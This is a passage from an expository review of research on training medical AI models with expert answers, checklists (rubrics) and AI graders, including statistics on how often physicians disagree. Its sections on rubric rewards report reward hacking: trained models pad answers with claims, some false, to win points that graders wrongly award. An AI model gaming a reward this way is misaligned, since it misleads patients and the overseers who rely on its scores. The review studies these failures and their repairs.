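Later studies found the same problem in longer answers. *FLAME* (2024) reported that answers written by people can introduce unfamiliar information and so encourage hallucination. A model became much less factual when trained on answers from another model that could look things up, but more factual when trained on a selection of its own answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) examined the mechanism further and found that newly learned names become more likely to appear even in unrelated contexts.

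*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared training a model on human-written text with training it on text it had written itself. In the medical experiment, researchers trained three models to explain medical terms, using either Wikipedia articles or the models' own explanations. They tried removing claims that Wikipedia did not support, or claims that a probe rated as likely to be false. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether a claim is true. The table shows the share of the models' claims about 100 other terms that an automatic checker found to be supported by Wikipedia.

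| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 43.6% | 33.2% |
| Wikipedia | 56.8% | 44.1% | 48.9% |
| Wikipedia, without claims the model doubted | 64.1% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Model's own text, claims kept at random | 41.1% | 47.9% | 41.2% |
| Model's own text, without claims Wikipedia did not support | 60.9% | 54.6% | 57.9% |
| Model's own text, without claims the model doubted | 68.8% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

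Each model did best when trained on its own text with its low-confidence claims removed, even though that text contained more errors than Wikipedia. Training on a random selection of the model's own claims gave much worse results. All the training examples contained the same number of claims, so length does not explain the differences between kinds of training text. Length does partly explain the gains over no training, because Mistral's explanations fell from about 66 claims each to about 10 after training, and a short explanation can be limited to the safest facts.

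The probes still depended on outside evidence, because the researchers trained them on claims they had checked against documents. The human-written text also came from an encyclopedia. A specialist writing explanations for a particular model could leave out facts the model was unlikely to have learned.

### Matching the answers to the model

One remedy is to edit expert answers so that they contain only what the model already knows. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model. The training data was 3,468 conversation openings written by volunteers and crowdworkers, so the experiment tests this kind of editing rather than the value of experts.

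The strictest method splits each answer into claims and turns every factual claim into five questions, which the model answers twice each. A claim stays if the model's answers support it on at least two of the questions and contradict it on no more than two. Another AI model then rewrites the original answer without the claims that failed. About 79% of the factual claims passed.

The researchers tested each version by asking for biographies of 500 people and checking the claims against Wikipedia.

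| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Model's own answers (the FLAME method) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Original answers without claims the model found improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Original answers without claims the model could not recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

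Removing the claims that the model could not recall gave the most reliable biographies, but the model refused half of the requests and made only about half as many true claims. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Removing improbable claims cut unsupported claims only to about 6,100 but kept almost all of the true ones. Training on the model's own unchecked answers did not help here, unlike in *FLAME*.

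A score that doesn't penalize refusals can make the strict method look better than it is. Becker and colleagues also report a measure that counts every refusal as fully accurate, and the strict method raised accuracy on it from 34% to 76%. They attribute the increase to the model becoming more cautious rather than better informed. In the biographies, most of the model's refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary version had made things up.

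The main drawback of this remedy for expert supervision is that it deletes corrections. If a model has learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy and a pharmacist writes that it is not, the filter removes the pharmacist's claim because the model cannot recall it. Matching answers to what the model has already learned can stop fine-tuning from encouraging guesses, but it leaves the model's existing errors in place. Becker and colleagues recommend further pretraining or letting the model look things up as better ways of adding knowledge.

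### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A developer can also keep the questions that the model cannot answer and change the answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced every unknown answer in an evenly mixed training set with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the results for every 100 new questions were:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
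| The true answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The model gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. Most people would probably accept that trade for a question about a drug dose. Longer training also no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered, which stayed at 61.8% even after 50 passes.

In reinforcement learning, the same choice depends on how the reward treats mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when the probability of being right is above

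$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

For example, if a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. This works only as well as the model can judge how likely it is to be right.

Both remedies tie the training data to a particular model. A newer model may be able to answer a question that its predecessor could not, and a label of "I don't know" would then teach it to withhold a correct answer. The experts' original answers remain valid, but the developer has to test the new model and repeat the matching. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million test runs to sort the facts for one model.

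### What else differs between expert and lay data

When a model trained on expert data is more accurate, expertise may not be the cause, because expert data usually differs from lay data in other ways.

A model can learn the style of preferred answers without becoming more accurate. Expert comparisons are expensive, so developers of medical models often treat an existing reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) examined this practice in models that interpret medical images and found that reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured than the model's. The trained model copied their length but did not become more accurate about the images, even though it had become good at telling preferred answers from rejected ones.

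Answer length can also distort the measurement. Suppose that 10% of claims are false whoever writes the training answers, but experts write 5 claims per answer and lay people write 20. A model that copies the experts will make an average of 0.5 false claims per answer, and one that copies the lay people will make 2. The expert data will look four times as good if we count false claims per answer, even though the same share of claims is false.

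Experts often work more carefully too, because they have more time or better instructions. The medical students in Hegselmann and colleagues' study practised on twelve examples, then followed a detailed protocol and spent about 18 minutes on each doctor's summary. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study were paid for less than three minutes per pair of answers. A model trained on the students' labels would probably do better than one trained on the crowdworkers' labels, but some of the advantage would come from the extra time.

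The questions can also differ between training stages. In earlier stages, Wang and colleagues used both conversations written by a team with medical expertise and conversations generated by Gemini, but for the physicians' preferences they used only the human-written ones. The final test used conversations from the same human-written collection. Any improvement from the physicians' preferences could therefore come partly from training on more relevant material, and lay raters' preferences on the same 147 conversations would have brought that benefit too.

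Comparisons between finished products are even harder to interpret. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that newer general models usually resisted medical hallucination well from the start, while older models, including some built for medicine, often did not. Because the medical models were also older, this result isn't evidence that medical training does harm. For the same reason, a new medical model outperforming an old general one is weak evidence that expert feedback made it more accurate.

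## Do checklists written by experts reward true answers?

Checklists written by experts reward the true statements that the experts thought to list, but they often don't penalize false ones. In 2026, several research groups trained models on checklists and got longer, more complete answers that other judges rated as less accurate or less useful. This was partly due to gaps in the checklists and to how AI graders applied them.

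### Why developers turned to checklists

A preference comparison covers only the two answers the expert saw, so the developer usually needs a reward model to judge other answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these models need many comparisons and tend to learn superficial features, such as length and formatting. Shan and Shao (2026) add in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a single numerical score is hard to interpret and doesn't capture the several qualities that make an answer good.

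With a rubric, an AI grader can score every new answer directly. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight answers to each of 5,166 questions in each of three passes. Checking these roughly 124,000 answers against about 11 criteria each took about 1.4 million judgements, more than any group of physicians could make. AI models wrote the rubrics for this study, but physicians have written rubrics for nearly as many conversations as the study had questions.

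### How HealthBench scores an answer

Those physicians worked on HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026). AI models generated most of the conversations, and the makers filtered them for quality. The model being tested writes the next reply, and GPT-4.1 judges whether the reply meets each criterion.

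Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive criteria describe things a reply should do, and negative ones describe things it should avoid, such as harmful advice. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts only positive points, so a perfect reply scores 1 and a reply with serious errors can score below zero. The overall result is the average score over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes a version that raises each negative score to zero before averaging, so a harmful reply counts the same as a useless one.

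Most criteria reward a reply for including particular content. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 HealthBench criteria to Google's AI summaries, and 70% of those criteria described content to include.

GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, although physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases used to measure this. The full set of cases covered only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used AI models to classify these criteria and found that most call for a value judgement. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 can check particular facts.

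The criteria themselves seem mostly sound. *Position* (2026) used an AI model, with some manual checks, to compare medical guidelines with the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later test with 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Of 985 criteria on clinical matters, the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. The contradiction rate of about 3% was no larger than the error rate the researchers allowed for in their method.

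### Turning criteria into rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a model rather than only to test it. For most of their experiments, AI models wrote the rubrics, usually from a reference answer by an expert or a stronger model. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the 16 and less likely if it scores below.

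The researchers tried two ways of calculating the reward. In one, the grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the share of available points the answer earns. In the other, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked best. Compared with a grader with no rubric, it raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, both in relative terms.

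A further experiment compared sources of rubrics. The researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| How the model learned | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI grader without a rubric | 23.9% |
| AI grader with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by AI, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
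| Rubrics by AI, with reference answers | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' own, but only when the AI had a reference answer to work from. Experts can apparently pass their knowledge to the model through a reference answer as well as through a checklist.

Rubrics based on reference answers also matched human preferences better. Gunjal and colleagues took practitioner-approved answers to about 3,000 HealthBench questions and made an altered version of each. Graders of every size preferred the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and more often still when the rubric's author had seen a reference answer, with small graders improving the most. However, the test shows only that rubrics help graders notice deliberate changes to an approved answer. Physicians choosing between two ordinary answers might disagree with the graders more often.

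HealthBench scores are also weak evidence of truthfulness here, because a model trained to satisfy checklists will tend to do well on a test made of checklists. The GPQA result is better evidence because GPQA questions have fixed answers, but the gain there was much smaller.

### How a false addition can pay

Suppose a pharmacist writes a rubric for grading answers to a patient's question about a drug. The rubric gives 5 points each for the usual dose, the daily maximum, the main side effect and a medicine to avoid. One model writes a short answer with three of these facts and nothing false, and scores 15 out of 20. Another writes a long answer that includes all four facts, but also cites a study that does not exist and falsely says the drug is safe in pregnancy. It scores 20 out of 20. Training on these scores would make answers like the long one more common.

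The pharmacist could add a criterion that takes away 5 points for any false medical claim. The long answer would then score 0.75, the same as the short one. A bigger penalty would put the short answer ahead, but a criterion counts only once, so the penalty would be the same for eleven false claims as for one.

The model can therefore gain points on average by adding claims, even ones that are probably false. Suppose an extra sentence has a 30% chance of supplying a listed fact and is otherwise false. With no penalty, it gains an average of 1.5 points. With the 5-point penalty, it loses an average of 2 points. If the answer has already incurred the penalty, the extra sentence again gains an average of 1.5 points. These figures assume that the grader can recognise a false claim that the pharmacist never mentioned.

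### Errors that no criterion covers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how such training affects accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with AI-written rubrics. In some runs they used a fairly reliable grader, GPT-OSS-120B, to separate the effects of bad rubrics from those of bad grading. Three leading models from different companies then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it.

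For the medical questions, the judges preferred the trained model 85.8% of the time when they had the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model 78.4% of the time. They also rated the answers on seven-point scales without using the rubric:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
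| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, accounted for 90.2% of the points, and criteria that require a claim to be correct or something to be absent accounted for only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

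Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the points on presence criteria and 22.5% on the other kind. Yet Mahmoud and colleagues found the same shift in quality when they tested the models on HealthBench questions. Their evidence is limited because AI models judged factual correctness, each training run was done only once, and nobody retrained a model with more penalties to see whether accuracy recovered.

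Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested rubrics more directly by planting errors in answers. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests, and another model inserted one error into each answer without seeing the rubric. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, invented studies and missed contraindications. Automatic checks confirmed that the rest of each answer was unchanged and that the error could plausibly affect the patient's care. Twelve clinical reviewers then examined 117 HealthBench pairs, each made up of an original answer and its altered version, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

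On all three tests, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the one with the error. Farrow and colleagues score each test as the share of pairs in which the original won plus half the share of ties. A rubric that could not tell the answers apart would get 0.5. HealthBench scored highest at 0.599, meaning the share of pairs the original won was only about 20 percentage points higher than the share it lost. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's 11, did little better than chance.

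HealthBench scored the original higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. Errors in doses and numerical thresholds were among those it detected least, even though the reviewers strongly agreed that these could change a patient's care. A physician writing a rubric can foresee a reply that sends a patient with chest pain home, but cannot list every wrong number a reply might contain.

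Another experiment by Farrow and colleagues supports this explanation. They used 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions, with rubrics that mostly checked specific facts. On the hardest pairs, removing the fact-checking criteria lowered the measure from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. Rubrics can therefore detect a false claim when they state the fact it contradicts.

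### When minor details outweigh the main advice

A rubric can also mislead training even when it lists all the right things, because points for minor details can offset a serious omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on AI-written medical rubrics, adding up the points in the usual way, then scored the model on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria shared across conversations, such as whether a reply states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

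Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and made the answers about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' shared criteria. One of these was that the reply should not bury its advice to see a doctor.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Neither of these two edits had a clear effect, because rewording alone changed the reward by about 1 point.

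Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives points for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total number of points in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it does not. Suppose a rubric has four equal criteria, and an answer meets all of them except the one that requires advice to call an ambulance. Adding up the points gives 0.75. If the criteria are split into two groups of two, the reward is 0.5, and if they form a single group, it is zero. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which describes something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

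| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, answers limited in length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovered less than half of the lost appropriateness. Asking the grader for one overall score, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, is simpler and worked as well as ProRubric in medicine, though ProRubric did better on science questions. Limiting the length of answers barely helped, which is a reason to doubt that training on length-adjusted scores, which HealthBench Professional uses, would solve the problem.

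Appropriate answers can still be false, and the effects were smaller on questions with fixed answers. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 62.6% when points were added up, but was nearly unchanged at 65.1% with ProRubric. In a larger model, both methods changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Zheng and colleagues propose another way to keep answers from earning credit for a few scattered details. Each question in their Chinese medical test has 30 criteria, and an answer gets no credit unless it meets at least ten. They chose ten because other physicians judged that physicians' own answers met 10.2 criteria on average. Leading AI models met 40% to 52% of the criteria, but GPT-5.1 graded their answers, so the figures are not directly comparable with the physicians'. A competent physician evidently leaves out most of what a rubric can list, and a model that covers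 more of it may not be giving better advice. The threshold also doesn't penalize false additions, and Zheng and colleagues leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### Mistakes by the AI grader

A complete rubric can still reward false answers if the grader applies it badly. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini. Before training, about 10% of its medical judgements gave credit that most of the three stronger models would have refused. During training, the share of newly won medical points that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% early on to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Reinforcement learning steers a model towards answers that the grader overrates, so a grader's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy during training.

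The graders wrongly awarded points in three ways, each accounting for about a third of the total. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving a dose without the daily maximum, when it only implied something, or when it addressed the right topic without making the required point. Both graders made these mistakes in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other grader.

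Comparing the graders shows roughly how much each cause contributes. Across the four main training runs, the overall quality of medical answers fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. Science answers fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Better grading therefore prevented more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths in science. The rest probably came mostly from the rubrics, although the strong grader also made some mistakes.

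In Farrow and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the rubrics seem to have been the main problem. Two other graders scored about 2,000 of the HealthBench pairs again, and ties were still the most common result. A more capable grader can't deduct points for an error that no criterion covers.

Graders can even give credit for something the response doesn't contain. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines vary by region, and the grader marked the criterion as met.

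Fan and Yoon measured how common this was by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and having GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the graders still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but the small difference between the two tests suggests that the required content often had little effect on the grading.

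Such credit can reverse the effect of training. Suppose a model writes two answers that score 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.2 of the second score is credit for advice that the answer doesn't contain. Training makes the second answer more likely, but with correct grading it would have scored 0.4 and become less likely.

Fan and Yoon also trained a model on HealthBench's own criteria, which physicians wrote. The reward rose during training, but the score from three stronger graders on the same kind of criteria fell. This casts some doubt on the gains Gunjal and colleagues reported, because in their main experiment they used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to grade them.

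The choice of grader also affects comparisons between finished models. *MeditronFO* (2026) evaluated GPT-OSS-120B on HealthBench with two other graders. One scored it 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and the other 16.3 points higher. HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if the same grader produced them.

### Repairs aimed at false claims

Several proposed fixes try to penalize false claims. Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each of their 13 kinds of error. On a sample of HealthBench questions, the new criteria caught 90.6% of invented evidence, 86.4% of needless urgent referrals and 61.8% of wrong treatments. But the researchers knew which errors they had planted, whereas a physician writing a rubric doesn't know which errors an answer will contain. The grader also often marked real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended.

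Zhu and colleagues changed the scoring instead. Ordinary grading gives an answer zero on a criterion whether it omits the fact or gets it wrong. Their grader gives 1 for a correct statement, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. Every rubric also has two general criteria, for factual correctness and appropriateness.

In the earlier example, the short true answer would meet three of the four specific criteria and both general ones. The long answer would meet all four specific criteria but fail one general criterion, factual correctness. Under ordinary grading with equal marks, both would score 5 out of 6. With the negative mark, the long answer would score 4 out of 6, one less than the short answer.

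The negative marks raised the average over six medical tests from 49.3 to 51.5. On the PubMedQA biomedical questions, which have fixed answers, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 71.6% but remained below the 76.4% the model had scored before any rubric training. On another set of medical exam questions, accuracy fell by one point. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

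*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) rewards precision as well as coverage. Each part of an answer has to be both necessary and factually correct, so padding lowers the score even when it is true. In the drug example, the long answer has full coverage, but only four of its six claims are true, so its precision is 0.67. The short answer has a coverage of 0.75 and a precision of 1. The harmonic mean, a common way to combine the two figures, is 0.80 for the long answer and 0.86 for the short one.

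Ryu and colleagues' method kept coverage about the same and made answers shorter. On HealthBench, the trained model's win rate against the untrained one was 74.1% with this method, up from 22.1% with ordinary rubric rewards. This is the largest improvement from any of the repairs, but the win rate measures overall quality, and the method still needs a grader that can tell which claims are true.

Fan and Yoon's fix changes the grader. For each criterion, it separately scores whether the answer meets the requirement, contains the required content and is supported by the evidence, and only the lowest score counts. The full method also rewrites unclear criteria during training and gives more weight to those the model keeps failing. Accuracy on PubMedQA was 6 to 20 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of the method's accuracy, so most of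 that gain did not require better grading. The method raised one model's score on the accuracy criteria for HealthBench's hardest questions from 10.6 to 13.0, and removing the evidence checks eliminated about half of that gain.

A grader can also look up claims. Farrow and colleagues took 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had missed the planted error, and had a program split each answer into claims and search for evidence on each one. The program flagged about 78% of the planted errors, and did especially well on wrong doses and invented evidence, which are hard to anticipate when writing a rubric. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked those answers for errors, so some of the flags may have been correct, and a clinician would have to find out which.

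## How often do experts disagree, and why?

When two doctors check an AI model's answer against the same yes/no criterion, they disagree about a quarter of the time. On broader questions, such as whether an answer shows enough empathy, experts can disagree much more. Some disagreements come from mistakes, and others arise because the experts know too little about the user or want different things from an answer. A developer has to work out the cause of a disagreement before trying to fix it, because a remedy for one cause can make another worse.

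### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even if the raters ignore the items. If two raters each pick 90% of answers at random to call acceptable, they will agree on 82% of the answers on average (0.9² + 0.1²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

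$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to the Japanese healthcare system. Pairs of physicians judged whether an AI answer to each conversation met its criteria, and they agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements. About 48% of the final labels were "met", so two physicians labelling at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time (0.48² + 0.52²). This gives a kappa of (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.51, which means the physicians reached about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

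Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. The same physicians also reviewed the criteria, and their raw agreement was 93.7%, but kappa was close to zero. Each reviewer objected to only about 3% of the criteria, so two who objected at random would have agreed about 94% of the time. The low kappa means that the two reviewers almost never objected to the same criterion, so either of them alone would have raised only about half of the objections. It doesn't mean that the criteria were bad.

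For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Suppose one rater gives three answers 2, 3 and 4 points, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. They rank the answers identically, but the usual version of the ICC is only 0.67, because it counts the second rater's leniency as disagreement. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The ICC can also be low because the answers are all about equally good, so that little of the variation in ratings comes from differences between them.

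None of these measures shows whether the raters are right, since experts who share a mistake agree perfectly.

### Physicians grading HealthBench answers

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, which OpenAI had collected to check HealthBench's AI grader. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, an AI answer and one criterion. Two physicians judged nearly every case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, slightly less often than the Japanese physicians. But HealthBench's physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, which makes agreement by chance more likely, so their kappa works out at only about 0.36.

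The researchers then divided the variation in the labels among its sources.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician (some mark more criteria as met than others) | 2.4% |
| Criterion (some are easier to meet than others) | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The last row, "everything else", includes more than disagreement. Because the analysis had no separate term for the quality of each answer, the row includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. It also includes physicians' different reactions to a particular answer and their inconsistency from one day to the next.

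Very little predicted whether two physicians would disagree on a case. The choice of criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement rates did not differ significantly between any two medical specialties. Physicians did not seem to disagree less within their own specialty, but the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had judged, so they could have missed a real effect.

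Physicians disagreed most about middling answers. If a criterion asks for advice to seek urgent care, every physician would accept "call an ambulance now" and none would accept "get some rest", but they may disagree about "see a doctor soon". If each physician independently has a probability $q$ of marking a criterion as met, two of them disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is 50% when $q$ is 0.5 but only 18% when $q$ is 0.9.

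Part of this peak is circular, however, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians who marked the criterion as met. With two physicians, a share of one half means that they disagreed. An analysis designed to reduce this problem found the same pattern, but the pattern explained 3.0% of the variation, down from 8.3%.

Missing information was more clearly linked to disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

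| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement are the probability that physicians disagree divided by the probability that they agree. These odds are 0.39 (0.28/0.72) when context is missing and 0.15 (0.132/0.868) when there is no uncertainty, a ratio of 2.55. The same ratio for real medical uncertainty is 1.01, so that kind of uncertainty made no detectable difference.

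Physicians likely disagree because they fill gaps in a question with different assumptions. If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe and gives no medical history, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a patient with kidney disease. When medicine has no settled answer, both physicians may know that and expect the response to reflect the uncertainty.

If supplying the missing details lowered the 28.0% to 13.2%, the disagreement rate across these cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, so most of the disagreement would remain. That is probably the largest reduction a developer could hope for, because conversations with missing context may also be harder to judge in other ways.

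### Three psychiatrists with different standards

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found much lower agreement in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and drinking. After a 90-minute session in which they practised and discussed their differences, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using written descriptions of each level. The table gives the ICC for five of the eight qualities.

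| Quality | One psychiatrist's ratings | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

All eight figures for a single psychiatrist fall between 0.087 and 0.295, well within the "poor" range. The low figures for harm may partly reflect how similar the answers were, since each psychiatrist's average harm rating was between 3.9 and 4.8 on a scale where 5 means no harm.

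Ratings differed most for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where they were an average of 0.60 points from the psychiatrists' mean. The average was 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder, the lowest of the ten categories. These averages are close, but seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A put avoiding harm first and accepted limited answers that did so. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which are usually unavailable to an AI model.

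These views led to very different ratings for boundaries. C gave a high rating only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. C rated 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the answers A rated a 4, C rated 96% a 2.

Some patterns fit the researchers' account less well. They say C saw the most potential for harm, because C gave the highest harm ratings. But high ratings on their scale mean less harm, so either C saw the least harm or someone misread the scale. The researchers also held the interviews after the rating, and people may give tidy principles for judgements they made less deliberately.

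This panel shows that experts can follow the same instructions conscientiously and still give very different labels. Its results don't establish how common such disagreement is among psychiatrists, because it had only three members, all trained in the United States and chosen partly for their different backgrounds.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Borgohain and Mariathas found that individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, while Jafari and colleagues found large and consistent differences between psychiatrists. These findings may differ mainly because the 2.4% measures only differences in overall leniency. For example, if two doctors judge the same 50 blunt and 50 gentle answers, and one accepts only the blunt answers while the other accepts only the gentle ones, they are equally lenient but disagree about all 100.

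The psychiatrists differed partly in this way. C's average was 1.69 points below A's for boundaries but about 0.4 points above A's for both harm ratings. HealthBench shows a hint of the same pattern. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed physicians to have different standards for different criteria, these differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% they had previously attributed to the criteria themselves. Physicians' readings of particular criteria may therefore matter more than their general leniency.

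The tasks also differed. Judging whether an answer meets one criterion leaves less room for personal standards than rating how well it handles boundaries on a five-point scale. Mental health may also divide experts more than general medicine does. Finally, one unusual rater has far more influence among three raters than among 186. But C was not the only source of disagreement, since A rated answers higher than B did almost three times as often as the reverse.

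### Experts who disagree with themselves

Neither study asked anyone to judge the same item twice, so some of the apparent disagreement between experts may come from individual experts being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

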